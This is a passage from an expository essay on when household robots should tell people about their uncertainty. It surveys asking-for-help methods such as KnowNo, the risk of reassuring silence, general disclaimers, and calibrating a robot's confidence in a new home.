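| its guesses were scattered | 25 | 16 | 200 |
| its guesses disagreed about the next move | 38 | 10 | 304 |
| either was true | 62 | 19 | 496 |
| both were true | 8 | 0 | 64 |

Under the strictest rule, CoBot never asked for help in a corridor. It was often unsure how far along it was, but every guess called for it to keep going. This is the best illustration of the second view because a person could have resolved the doubt, but the answer would not have changed what CoBot did.

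In the second row, however, CoBot asked 38 times when it checked only whether its guesses led to different next moves. Under that rule, a single stray guess was enough to trigger a question, even if the guess was very unlikely and CoBot could easily have turned round. A doubt can affect the plan without being worth half a minute of someone's time, so the robot also has to weigh how likely the guess is and how much a wrong move would lose.

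CoBot took no longer when it asked rarely. It finished in 1,653 seconds under the strictest rule, 1,692 when it never asked, and 2,015 when it asked in either case. The difference between the first two times is too small to mean much, but the extra five or six minutes when it asked most often is large enough to take seriously.

Rosenthal and colleagues then had five real visitors follow CoBot to four meetings each. CoBot asked them all nearly the same number of questions. One visitor thought the number was about right, three thought it was somewhat too high, and one thought it was far too high and would not use the robot again unless it asked fewer questions. Five people are too few to establish a typical value for $c$, but their answers suggest that one value for everybody would be wrong.

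### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

A robot that plans with a language model needs a way to decide from the model's output when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method for this called KnowNo. In the standard example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

KnowNo gives the language model the instruction and a written description of the scene, and has it generate four possible next steps, labelled A to D. It adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". It then asks the model which option is right and reads off the probability the model assigns to each letter. Using single letters avoids having to compare whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.

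These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios in which they knew the right answer. For each one, they calculated a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that answer, so a high score means the model rated the right answer as unlikely.

Suppose the user wants the robot to choose correctly at least 85% of the time. KnowNo sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $401 \times 0.85$, rounded up, which is the 341st. If that score is 0.92, then in 341 of the 400 scenarios the right answer had a probability of at least 0.08. The robot's threshold is therefore 0.08. (In practice, Ren and colleagues adjust the level slightly so that the guarantee is 99% certain to hold for the particular 400 scenarios they drew.)

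In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. Suppose the woman asks for a cup, and the model gives 0.55 to the white cup, 0.30 to the blue cup, and 0.06 or less to everything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks, "The white cup or the blue one?" If the white cup had 0.93 and nothing else reached 0.08, only the white cup would remain, and the robot would fetch it without asking.

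If new situations resemble the 400 examples and the person answers correctly, the options the robot keeps will include the right one at least 85% of the time. This holds no matter how poor the language model's probabilities are, because with worse probabilities the robot keeps more options and asks more often. In a home the robot has never seen, new situations may not resemble the examples.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google language model. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85% correct choices chose correctly in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a set level, asked in 81% of trials to reach the same accuracy. Across all their experiments, KnowNo reduced the amount of help by 10 to 24%. KnowNo's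 guarantee covers whether the robot chooses the right action, but not whether it carries that action out successfully. The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks.

By the standards of the second view, KnowNo still talked a lot. In a test where a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to someone's preferences, it asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Many of these questions were useful, since without help it would have planned correctly in only 41% of trials. But KnowNo doesn't consider how much a mistake would matter. It asks whether someone wants the white cup or the blue cup even if she would happily drink from either.

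The opposite error is more serious. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to her morning pills and 0.05 to her evening pills. Only the morning pills pass the threshold, so it hands them over without asking. Under the expected-cost rule, it would ask if a mix-up were worse than losing ten minutes, which it surely would be. Anirudha Majumdar, the senior author, told MIT Technology Review in *These robots know when to ask for help* (2023) that a cleaning robot could be given more independence, while a medical one should be extremely cautious. A home robot that handles both cups and pills would need a different target for each.

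KnowNo also assumes that the written description of the scene is correct and complete, a limitation that matters in the flat. It can handle an ambiguous request for a cup when two are in view, but its guarantee does not cover a cup that the robot has mistaken for a vase.

### What newer planners do

Planners published in 2026 decide when to speak in different ways. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026), two software agents share a simulated kitchen where new orders keep arriving. Each agent keeps a probability for every way of dividing up the work and sends a message when the entropy of these probabilities reaches a set fraction of its maximum.

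With four possible divisions of work, the maximum entropy is two bits. If the threshold is half the maximum, or one bit, an agent that gives 0.7 to one division and 0.1 to each of the others has an entropy of about 1.4 bits, so it sends a message such as "I'm cooking the potato and you're chopping the lettuce." If its probabilities are 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is about 0.6 bits, so it sends nothing and keeps working.

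When both agents could see the whole kitchen, talking made little difference, because each could see what the other was doing. When they could see only part of it, the agents that talked finished 18 time steps sooner on average than the same agents did without messages. This fits the second view, since talking helped only where the listener lacked the information. However, Groholski and colleagues ran only six trials per condition, with no human partners, and assumed that sending messages carried no penalty.

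Entropy alone would be a poor trigger for speaking in the flat. The robot's probabilities for the cups are as spread out as they can be, so it would mention them even on a day when nobody wanted a drink. The rule would keep the robot quiet then, because the loss would be zero.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the rule. Its drone delivers supplies in a search-and-rescue exercise and is often unsure which objects it can fly through or past. The drone first works out which object is the target, asking if it has to. It then finds the best route under each set of assumptions about the obstacles it is unsure about, and ignores any obstacle that affects none of these routes. In one example, it never asks about a yellow box because no promising route passes it.

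For the remaining obstacles, the drone compares all the ways it could question the operator and picks the one with the lowest expected penalty. Each interruption adds 10 points and each obstacle mentioned adds 1. Asking about two obstacles together therefore adds 12 points, while asking about one adds 11, plus another 11 if the second question turns out to be necessary. Asking together has the lower expected penalty if the chance of needing the second answer is above one in eleven.

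A home robot could apply this directly. Most of the disruption comes from being interrupted at all, so if the robot has to ask about the cups and will probably need to ask about the tea towels too, it should ask about both at once.

Fang and colleagues tested the drone in real flights with only three spoken commands, all in one room. It completed all three tasks with an average of 1.3 questions, compared with 2.7 when it asked about every doubt. A drone that never asked completed one of the three. In simulation, where they ran 25 scenarios five times each, the drone again always succeeded and asked 57% fewer questions than one that asked about everything.

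Fang and colleagues also built a mode in which the drone doesn't talk. It watches where a human-driven vehicle is heading, infers which task the driver has chosen, and either joins in or takes a different one. This cut the time for the whole job by 25% compared with a drone that ignored its partner. The robot in the flat could likewise wait a few seconds if the woman is already walking towards a cupboard. The two modes do not yet work together, so the drone cannot watch first and then ask if watching fails.

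Developers also give language models rules about when to speak up. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists largely of direct instructions to its models, with a chain of command for settling conflicts between instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on one edition, lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines, along with stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate". A robot's designer would still have to decide what is appropriate when the listener is carrying a hot pan, and can use $L$ and $c$ to do so.

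### What a question does to the person who answers it

So far, the only drawback of asking a question has been the time it takes. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found another effect that designers should consider. They had 180 people use a text assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

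Two of the three answers each participant saw broke a requirement written on the same screen. In one case, a lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install it themselves, respected the reply, and then recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more of the correct answers unchanged (76% against 61%), but they also accepted more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%). They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the mistake was in a part that a question had dealt with, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere.

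Some of this may be due to better-fitting answers rather than to being asked. The assistant followed the preferences people had given and chose at random where it hadn't asked, so people who had answered questions had less reason to request changes. But better fit doesn't easily explain why they read faster or were less likely to point out a mistake in a part they had been asked about (23% against 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel understood, and so less inclined to check. Ratings of general trust in the assistant did not change.

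If the effect carries over to robots, which nobody has shown, the woman may tell the robot where the cups are and then not notice it putting one down at the edge of the worktop. The rule can allow for this by adding the expected time lost when asking makes her miss a later mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the robot will make a later mistake that wastes five minutes, and that asking makes her 13 percentage points more likely to miss it, as with the faulty answers. The added loss is $0.2 \times 0.13 \times 5$, or 0.13 minutes, which lowers the threshold for speaking from 0.83 to 0.79. The change is small for cups but would be large if the later mistake involved her pills.

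Asking may also have benefits. Dylan Losey, a robotics researcher at Virginia Tech who wasn't involved in KnowNo, told MIT Technology Review that studies show people prefer robots that ask questions, and that asking makes the robots' decisions more transparent. But people can like a robot that asks and still want it to ask less, as CoBot's visitors did.

### Guessing what she doesn't know

The second view is awkward to apply because the robot has to predict what she would do if it kept quiet, which depends on what she already knows and believes. Groholski and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger may miss this because it measures the speaker's doubt, not what the listener knows.

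Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, offer one way to make the prediction. Their robot models what the user thinks its plan might be, then chooses the statements that would most increase the probability of the true plan in that model. Suppose the user thinks the robot has one of four goals, all equally likely. "I will go into the corridor" fits all four, so it wouldn't help the user tell them apart. "I will pick up a red circle" might fit only one, in which case it would identify the robot's goal.

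In a test of this idea, ten people tried to guess the goal of a simulated warehouse robot from its statements. When the robot made its most informative statements first, people guessed correctly 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed to hear about half the plan when the robot described it backwards, and nearly all of it when the robot described it from start to finish.

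The test was favourable because Persiani and Hellström assume that the user reasons about the robot with the same kind of model that the robot has of itself, and because their participants all started out equally ignorant of the goal. The woman in the flat has a year of experience with the robot and her own theories about it. Informing her is also different from changing what she does, since she might learn a lot from a description of the robot's route to the kettle and have no use for it.

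A supporter of the second view can reply that the robot often needs only a rough guess at $r$, the chance that speaking would lead her to do something that prevents the error. The robot should speak when $r(1-p)L > c$. For the cups, this holds for any $r$ above 19%, so the robot should ask unless it is fairly sure that she can't or won't help. For the milk, it doesn't hold even at $r = 1$. The robot can also use her replies to revise its estimate of $r$, lowering it if she says "no idea, ask my son".

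The reply is much weaker for "I know your habits better than I know this kitchen." In this case, $r$ depends on whether she was about to repeat her instructions or watch the wrong step, which the robot can't observe. She may just say "all right", and the robot still won't know whether the sentence made any difference. Designers could let her set how talkative the robot is, as LookOut's users could, but that would determine only $c$, and $r$ would still be unknown.

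Once she has noticed that the robot asks when it is unsure, she may also reasonably take its silence to mean that it is confident. She would usually be right about the cups, but the robot is just as quiet about the loose tile, which isn't on its map.

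## The view that a general warning is safer

A general warning such as "I can sometimes make mistakes" covers everything the robot might get wrong, including the loose tile, which a robot that speaks only about its own doubts will never mention. It also covers mistakes that an uncertainty score can miss, such as when UQ-DAAAM's captioning model mistook a bicycle rack for a phone booth.

A general disclaimer is also hard to get wrong, because it doesn't describe what the robot has computed. A specific disclosure depends on an internal state variable, which may be badly calibrated, and on a verbaliser, which may misreport it, since language models' accounts of themselves can be unfaithful. For example, a confidence figure that was accurate in the old kitchen may be far too high in the new one. The disclaimer takes little work too, because a designer can write it once for every home, without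 computing scores or setting thresholds.

A general warning does not distinguish what the robot is likely to get right from what it is likely to get wrong. Anyone who prefers one therefore has to argue that specific disclosures would mislead the woman, and that misleading her would be worse than leaving her to guess where the mistakes are.

### What she might infer from silence

If the robot says only "I don't know which cupboard the cups are in," she may conclude that it has no doubts about the rest of the kitchen. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this kind of inference with news headlines. It predicted that warnings on some false headlines would make people more likely to believe headlines without warnings, including false ones that nobody had checked.

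The inference can be reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues model a reader who uses Bayes' rule and allows for the chance that fact-checkers have checked a headline and the chance that they got it wrong. This reader comes to believe unmarked headlines more than before.

A similar calculation works for the robot. Let $q$ be the woman's initial confidence that the robot is right about some object, $d$ the chance that it speaks up when it is wrong, and $f$ the chance that it speaks up when it is right. If it says nothing, her confidence should become

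$$\frac{q(1-f)}{q(1-f)+(1-q)(1-d)}$$

Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the robot is right, and it speaks up in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 10% of the cases where it is right. If it stays silent, her confidence should rise to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 90%, because its silence is evidence that it is right.

Now suppose she is 80% sure that the floor is safe. The robot cannot detect loose tiles, so $d$ and $f$ are both 0, and its silence should leave her at 80%. If she assumes that it checks the floor the way it checks the worktop, her confidence will rise to 90%, and she will think a loose tile is half as likely as she should. Specific disclosures mislead her because she overestimates what the robot can detect.

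### The headline experiments

Pennycook and colleagues first had 5,271 Americans rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without the tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were about a third as large as the drop. When the researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified them.

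The second experiment used a more noticeable warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants were told that fact-checkers had examined three quarters of the 32 headlines, and said which headlines they would consider sharing. In one group, 12 of the 16 false headlines carried the stamp. This group would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps. The group that saw stamps would also consider sharing more of the true headlines, 44.5% compared with 40.9%.

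The stamps still did more good than harm. At these rates, people would have shared about 4.8 of the 16 false headlines without stamps and 3.4 with them. If only four false headlines had carried stamps, people would have shared 5.0 at the same rates. That probably overstates the harm, because an unmarked headline is less reassuring to readers who know that fact-checkers examine few headlines. Still, the calculation suggests that a robot could do harm by disclosing a small share of its mistakes if its user thought it was disclosing most of them.

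A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines, so they could tell that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines. The implied truth effect disappeared, and people were slightly less willing to share unmarked headlines than when there were no stamps. The robot could do something similar by saying, "I've looked over the worktop, but not the floor." The woman would then have no reason to feel reassured when it gives no warning about the floor.

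The effect is unlikely to be the same size in a kitchen. The participants were judging one kind of thing, with little to go on except the headline and the stamp. The woman can look at the floor herself, and she may not think a remark about cups has anything to do with tiles. In Zheng and colleagues' text-assistant experiment, answering questions made people only slightly more likely to accept a mistake in a part the questions hadn't covered, so the assistant's silence about a part seems to have reassured them little. However, the assistant didn't admit to any doubts in its questions, so this is only indirect evidence about disclosures.

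### Warnings at the moment of use

A fixed spoken warning can change what people intend to do. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people ask four simulated voice assistants medication questions that real assistants had answered in potentially harmful ways. After some answers, the assistant warned the listener not to act on the advice before talking to a doctor. People who heard this warning were much more likely to say they would contact a health professional first.

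This disclaimer included an instruction, unlike "I can sometimes make mistakes." A home robot could say, "Please read the label before you take any pills I bring you." The wording would never change, and it would protect her from a mix-up the robot hadn't noticed.

Bickmore and colleagues also tested a signal that varied from case to case. Before answering, the assistant repeated the question either correctly or in a garbled form. People who heard the correct version were more likely to say they would follow the advice, even though it was potentially harmful. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the disclaimer (a test statistic of 3.1, compared with 43.5), and it is significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test. But if the effect is real, it supports the case for a general warning, because evidence that the assistant had understood the question made people more willing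 to trust a bad answer.

The rest of what a system says may weaken its disclaimer. In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran a user study on the persuasive power of limitation disclaimers and an authoritative style. A robot could create the same conflict by admitting that it makes mistakes and then stating without hesitation that the pills on the tray are the morning ones.

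Written disclaimers had no clear effect in *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory survey by Todkar (2026). Its 52 participants read short texts about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Placement made no significant difference to how much they said the disclaimer had influenced them. This measure is doubtful, though, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there wasn't one, and at 3.23 to 3.40 when there was.

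One participant's comment is more useful than the ratings. The participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in what it said. If the woman reacts the same way, she will credit the robot with self-knowledge because of a general disclaimer, even though the disclaimer makes no claim about the robot's internal state and the robot would have given it whatever it had computed.

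### The same warning every day

People may also stop noticing a warning they hear constantly, which psychologists call habituation. Bickmore and colleagues, citing an earlier review, note that designers must use spoken warnings sparingly, or users will become annoyed and ignore them, especially if they are false alarms. Todkar suspects habituation because the banner had the least influence on people reading about AI, with a rating of 3.11. But that is almost identical to the 3.12 for no disclaimer, and the survey did not follow anyone over time. Neither experiment lasted long enough to measure how quickly people stop noticing a warning.

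The problem could be serious for a robot that someone lives with. If the robot does 20 jobs a day and gives the disclaimer before each one, the woman hears it 7,300 times in a year. If it makes a mistake in one job out of 20, 6,935 of those warnings come before a job that goes well. On the first morning in the flat, when the robot is much more likely to make a mistake, she hears the same warning and has good reason to ignore it.

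The robot could give the warning once, during setup, but she would have heard it a year before the move. Repeating it when something changes would be better. For the first few days in a new home, the robot could say "I'm new to this flat, so I may get things wrong here" using only a record of the address, without estimating any probabilities. But it would wrongly stay quiet if someone rearranged the kitchen, because the address would be the same.

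### Limits explained in advance

A manual can be much more precise than a spoken disclaimer. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that describe the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks, and the human oversight it needs. These duties do not apply yet, and they would cover a home robot only if it counted as high-risk.

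The instructions are for "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system for personal purposes. If a care company supplied the robot, the instructions would be meant for the company rather than the woman. If she did read them, she might learn that the robot finds fewer objects in homes it has just entered, but not which cupboard it was unsure about. She would also have to remember them at half past seven in the morning, whereas a spoken warning would reach her as she was deciding whether to help.

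In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving people information before they use an AI system helps them judge it. They had 418 people in the UK assess a system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. One group saw no examples beforehand, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

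Every prediction came with a reliability score that showed how closely the image resembled the system's training data. A robot that says it is in an unfamiliar kitchen would be reporting roughly the same thing. The experiment therefore tests what an advance warning adds when people already have a score for each case.

Learning about the distortions added little. People who had learned about them differed from those who had seen no examples on only three of six measures of how well their trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance. Ventura and colleagues found no effect on a general trust questionnaire after allowing for differences between participants. People's trust also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases.

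Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned in advance. The set of cases people saw explained 30.6% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introductions explained another 3.2%. But part of this difference comes from how calibration was measured, as the distance between someone's trust and the system's performance on the cases they saw. That distance would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same rating every time. The figures for the trust ratings themselves were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

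### Carlone's objection

Luca Carlone of MIT, the senior author of the UQ-DAAAM paper, thinks that robots need more than a general warning. In Science X's *Chimney or squirrel?*, a reprint of the MIT News announcement, he contrasts ChatGPT with physical AI, for which "it is not enough to simply put a disclaimer". He says that a robot must know what it doesn't know for people to use it safely.

The announcement gives the example of a robot that has recorded a defibrillator as a fire extinguisher. If someone asks it to fetch the defibrillator in an emergency, it may not know where to find one. A disclaimer would be true but useless, because the person needs the defibrillator. A chatbot's user can often check an answer before acting on it, but a robot may already have gone the wrong way.

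Carlone makes a stronger case for measuring uncertainty than for telling people about it. UQ-DAAAM uses its scores to choose extra views, and it can correct a label without a message to the user. A designer could accept his whole argument and still have the robot give only a general disclaimer. He also cites no experiment on how people respond to disclaimers, and he is announcing his own group's method for solving the problem.

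*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a literature review for the US Department of Energy, gives a reason to say more. It concludes that people benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain instead of only saying that it is. By that standard, "I've only been in this kitchen for an hour" is better than "I'm not sure about this kitchen." However, the review covered research on decision support for analysts and other experts, and Dreslin and Baweja had not yet carried out their own study.

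### Giving both warnings

The robot could combine the two by saying, "I don't know which cupboard the cups are in, and there may be other things here I've missed." The second half gives her a reason not to assume the rest of the kitchen is safe.

If the second half takes three seconds, including it in two specific disclosures a day takes about 37 minutes of her time over a year. Adding it to all 20 daily jobs would take about six hours. With only the specific disclosures, the robot would give no warning on mornings when it had no doubts but was wrong. A fixed warning for the first few days in a new home could partly address this.

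She might also get used to the second half and stop listening before the robot reached it, so "I haven't checked the floor" would probably be better when that is true. With every dose of her pills, the robot could repeat the instruction to read the label, even when it was certain it had brought the right ones.

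## Whether confidence about a person and about a place can be compared

A robot that says "I know your habits better than I know this kitchen" is comparing two kinds of knowledge, so it needs to score its confidence in each on a common scale. Someone who prefers a general warning could argue that no such scale exists, and that the robot would be claiming something it hasn't measured.

### Two measures that disagree

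Entropy is a natural candidate, because a robot can calculate it for any question with a list of possible answers. If the answers have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Its highest possible value is $\log_2 n$, and dividing by this maximum gives the normalised entropy:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\log_2 n}$$

This always lies between 0 and 1, however many answers there are.

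Suppose the robot making breakfast has to predict whether the woman will want toast or porridge. It gives toast a probability of 0.7 and porridge 0.3. It also has to find the jam, which could be in any of 64 places in the flat. It gives one shelf a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among the remaining 63 places.

The entropy for toast or porridge is 0.88 bits out of a possible 1, so the normalised entropy is 0.88. For the jam it is 3.99 bits out of a possible 6, or 0.66. By normalised entropy, the robot knows the flat better than it knows her. But its best guess is more likely to be right about her breakfast (70%) than about the jam (50%).

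The robot scores higher on the flat under normalised entropy because the measure reflects the share of its doubt that the robot has removed. With no information, the robot would have a 50% chance of guessing her breakfast and a 1.6% chance of guessing where the jam was. It has removed about 2 of the 6 bits of doubt about the jam, but only 0.12 of the 1 bit about breakfast. In that sense it has learned more about the flat, which might interest an engineer. But the woman needs to know which guess to check, and the guess about the jam is more likely to be wrong.

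Normalised entropy also depends on how the designer divides up the flat. If the list included another 64 places that the robot had already ruled out, the entropy would still be 3.99 bits, but the maximum would rise to 7 bits and the normalised entropy would fall to 0.57. The robot would appear to know the flat better without being any more likely to find the jam. If the designer instead grouped the original 64 places into eight cupboards of eight, the normalised entropy would rise to 0.75, even though the robot's chance of choosing the right cupboard, 56%, would be higher than its chance of choosing the right place.

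The chance of being right also changes with the grouping, from 50% to 56%, but here the task determines which figure to use. If the robot only has to open the right cupboard, the correct figure is 56%.

### A record of how often the robot is right

A better comparison uses the chance that the robot's best guess is right on each question relevant to the current task. For breakfast, those are the questions about toast and jam. If other questions counted, the robot could claim to know her well by including hundreds of easy predictions, such as that she will go to bed tonight.

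The 70% and 50% are still the robot's own figures, and either could be wrong. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Here $C$ is the confidence that the robot states, and $Y$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. To measure how far a real robot departs from this, they use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort $N$ results by confidence and divide them into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$. In its simplest form, the error is

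$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of results in a group, acc is the share that were right, and conf is the average confidence.

The table below is an invented record of the robot's first week in the flat, split by how confident it was.

| Subject | Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
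| The woman | 70% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| The woman | 90% | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| The flat | 50% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| The flat | 80% | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.067$, or 0.08, for the woman and $0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.35$, or 0.32, for the flat. The robot is slightly underconfident about her and very overconfident about the flat, so lowering all its confidence figures together would make the ones about her worse.

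The robot therefore needs a separate record for each subject. Zollo and Zemel found a similar problem within individual robot models, which were overconfident about some dimensions of movement and underconfident about others. They proposed fitting a separate correction to each dimension, since a robot opens and closes its gripper in nearly every task but may rarely roll its wrist.

After correction, the robot's 70% for toast becomes 80%, and its 50% for the jam becomes 20%. It could then say, "I'm usually right about what you want, but this week I've mostly been wrong about where things are." The robot would be describing only its two records on questions like the ones breakfast raises, not her habits in general or the parts of the kitchen it hasn't had to predict.

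The robot also needs enough results. If it had made five predictions about her and five about the flat, and been right four times about her and once about the flat, the difference would mean little, because a robot that was right half the time about both would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine.

Sometimes a robot's stated confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeds, so a record of past results can't correct it. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. On simulated household tasks, the model's confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.45. Retraining on successful and failed attempts raised the AUROC to 0.73, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. Without such retraining, a home robot with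 the same problem could report only its overall success rates for the woman and for the flat, but those would be enough to compare the two.

### When the record comes from another home

On the first morning in the flat, the robot has no record of how often its guesses there are right. It has a long record from the old house, where it may have been right half the time when it was 50% confident about a location. If it applies that record to the new kitchen, it will stay 50% confident about where the jam is.

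Calibration can get much worse under such a change. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested a model that watches a robot attempt a task and estimates the probability that it succeeded. The model's ECE was 0.032 on a type of robot it had trained on, but 0.148 on robots and laboratories that were new to it. Its AUROC worsened much less, from 0.993 to 0.890. Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

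To decide which cupboard to open first, the robot only has to rank its guesses about cupboards, and that ranking may hold up fairly well in a new kitchen. But if it compares its confidence about the cupboards with its confidence about the person's breakfast, guesses made with 50% confidence must be right equally often for both, and moving to a new kitchen can change that.

Correcting the confidence figures in advance may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test that fitted temperature scaling to clear satellite images and then applied it to cloudy ones. For one model under heavy cloud, the expected calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. The correction was based only on clear images, just as a record from the old house contains no information about the flat.

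The robot might also be worst at detecting its mistakes in the places where it makes the most. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared five uncertainty scores on simulated tasks after moving the objects. In three of the sets of tasks, the best score's AUROC fell with the robot's success rate, from 0.96 where the robot succeeded in 44% of attempts to 0.89 where it succeeded in 33% and 0.64 where it succeeded in 21%. In the last of these sets, the worst score's AUROC was 0.37. Three sets are too few to establish a rule, but a robot that followed this pattern would measure its uncertainty least reliably in the least familiar kitchen.

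A robot can be well calibrated in new conditions if it can practise in them first. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, report ECEs between 0.02 and 0.04 on simulated tasks with changed layouts, lighting, cameras and other conditions, but they had refitted their method to labelled successes and failures from each changed set of tasks. On a real arm, the average ECE over 151 attempts was 0.10, and it was worst, at 0.16, for folding a towel, which the robot managed only half the time. If a home robot needed a few weeks of mistakes to calibrate itself, the kitchen would no longer be unfamiliar by the time it had done so.

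Some evidence suggests that a record from elsewhere can work. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) applies the same family of methods as KnowNo to a simpler problem, how far a robot's movements depart from its predictions. For a robot moving on a flat plane, calibration data from other environments worked about as well as data from the test environment. The method used camera images to adjust its uncertainty, and without them it couldn't distinguish familiar regions from unfamiliar ones.

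*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) supports the same approach for recognising objects in three dimensions. On degraded input, ordinary corrections barely changed calibration. Corrections that accounted for how unusual the input was did consistently better, and they also improved the calibration of object labels when fitted to street scenes in Boston and tested in Singapore.

For the flat, this suggests that the robot should set its confidence using its past accuracy in places that were similarly new to it. Its first week in the old house is a better guide than its last, and the first mornings of other robots of the same model in new homes would be better still. If those robots had been right 25% of the time when they said they were 50% confident, this one could start at 25% for its guess about where the jam is. The method would fail if the flat had the same fitted kitchen as the old house, because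 the robot would treat it as familiar even though she had put everything somewhere else.

### Why the two models are not independent

So far the comparison has treated the woman and the flat as separate subjects. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating them in software. It scores a robot's camera images, the instruction and the robot's own physical state separately, measuring how far each input is from the training examples. In simulation, these scores could identify which input was unfamiliar.

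All the scores run from 0 to 1, but they aren't comparable because each uses its own scale of distance. Keller and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to failure. They needed further scores, computed after the model had mixed its inputs, to detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. For example, the woman and a fitted kitchen may both be familiar to the robot, but it has never seen her use this kitchen.

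That matters because some of her habits may have depended on the old rooms. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* cites a definition of habits as automatic responses formed by repeating actions in stable circumstances. A move disrupts those circumstances. The review *Pro-environmental habits* says early research suggests that attempts to change people's habits work better after they move.

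The changes may not come at once. Some people interviewed for *Motivations for active commuting* had planned their new journey to work in detail before moving but still changed it afterwards, in some cases months later. These studies concern travel and environmental behaviour, so they don't show how often breakfast habits change. But they give the robot reason to expect that its record from the old house overstates how well it can predict her in the new one.

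Even a stable preference can depend on the state of the room. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) includes a study in which 12 people described how far a robot should stay from a stove. Seven shared a general preference, and the other five described their own variations. Some of the differences appeared only when the stove was off. One person then didn't mind how close the robot came, while another still wanted it to avoid the space directly above the stove. A robot could learn either preference perfectly and still violate it by misjudging whether the stove was on.

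The robot also needs to know about the place to work out what someone in it believes. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested this at Tufts University with recordings of pairs of people. One person walked around a building looking for coloured boxes, while the other used an incomplete map to give directions over an audio link. Three older language models were given transcripts of six conversations, totalling 1,142 utterances, and had to record what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do after each utterance.

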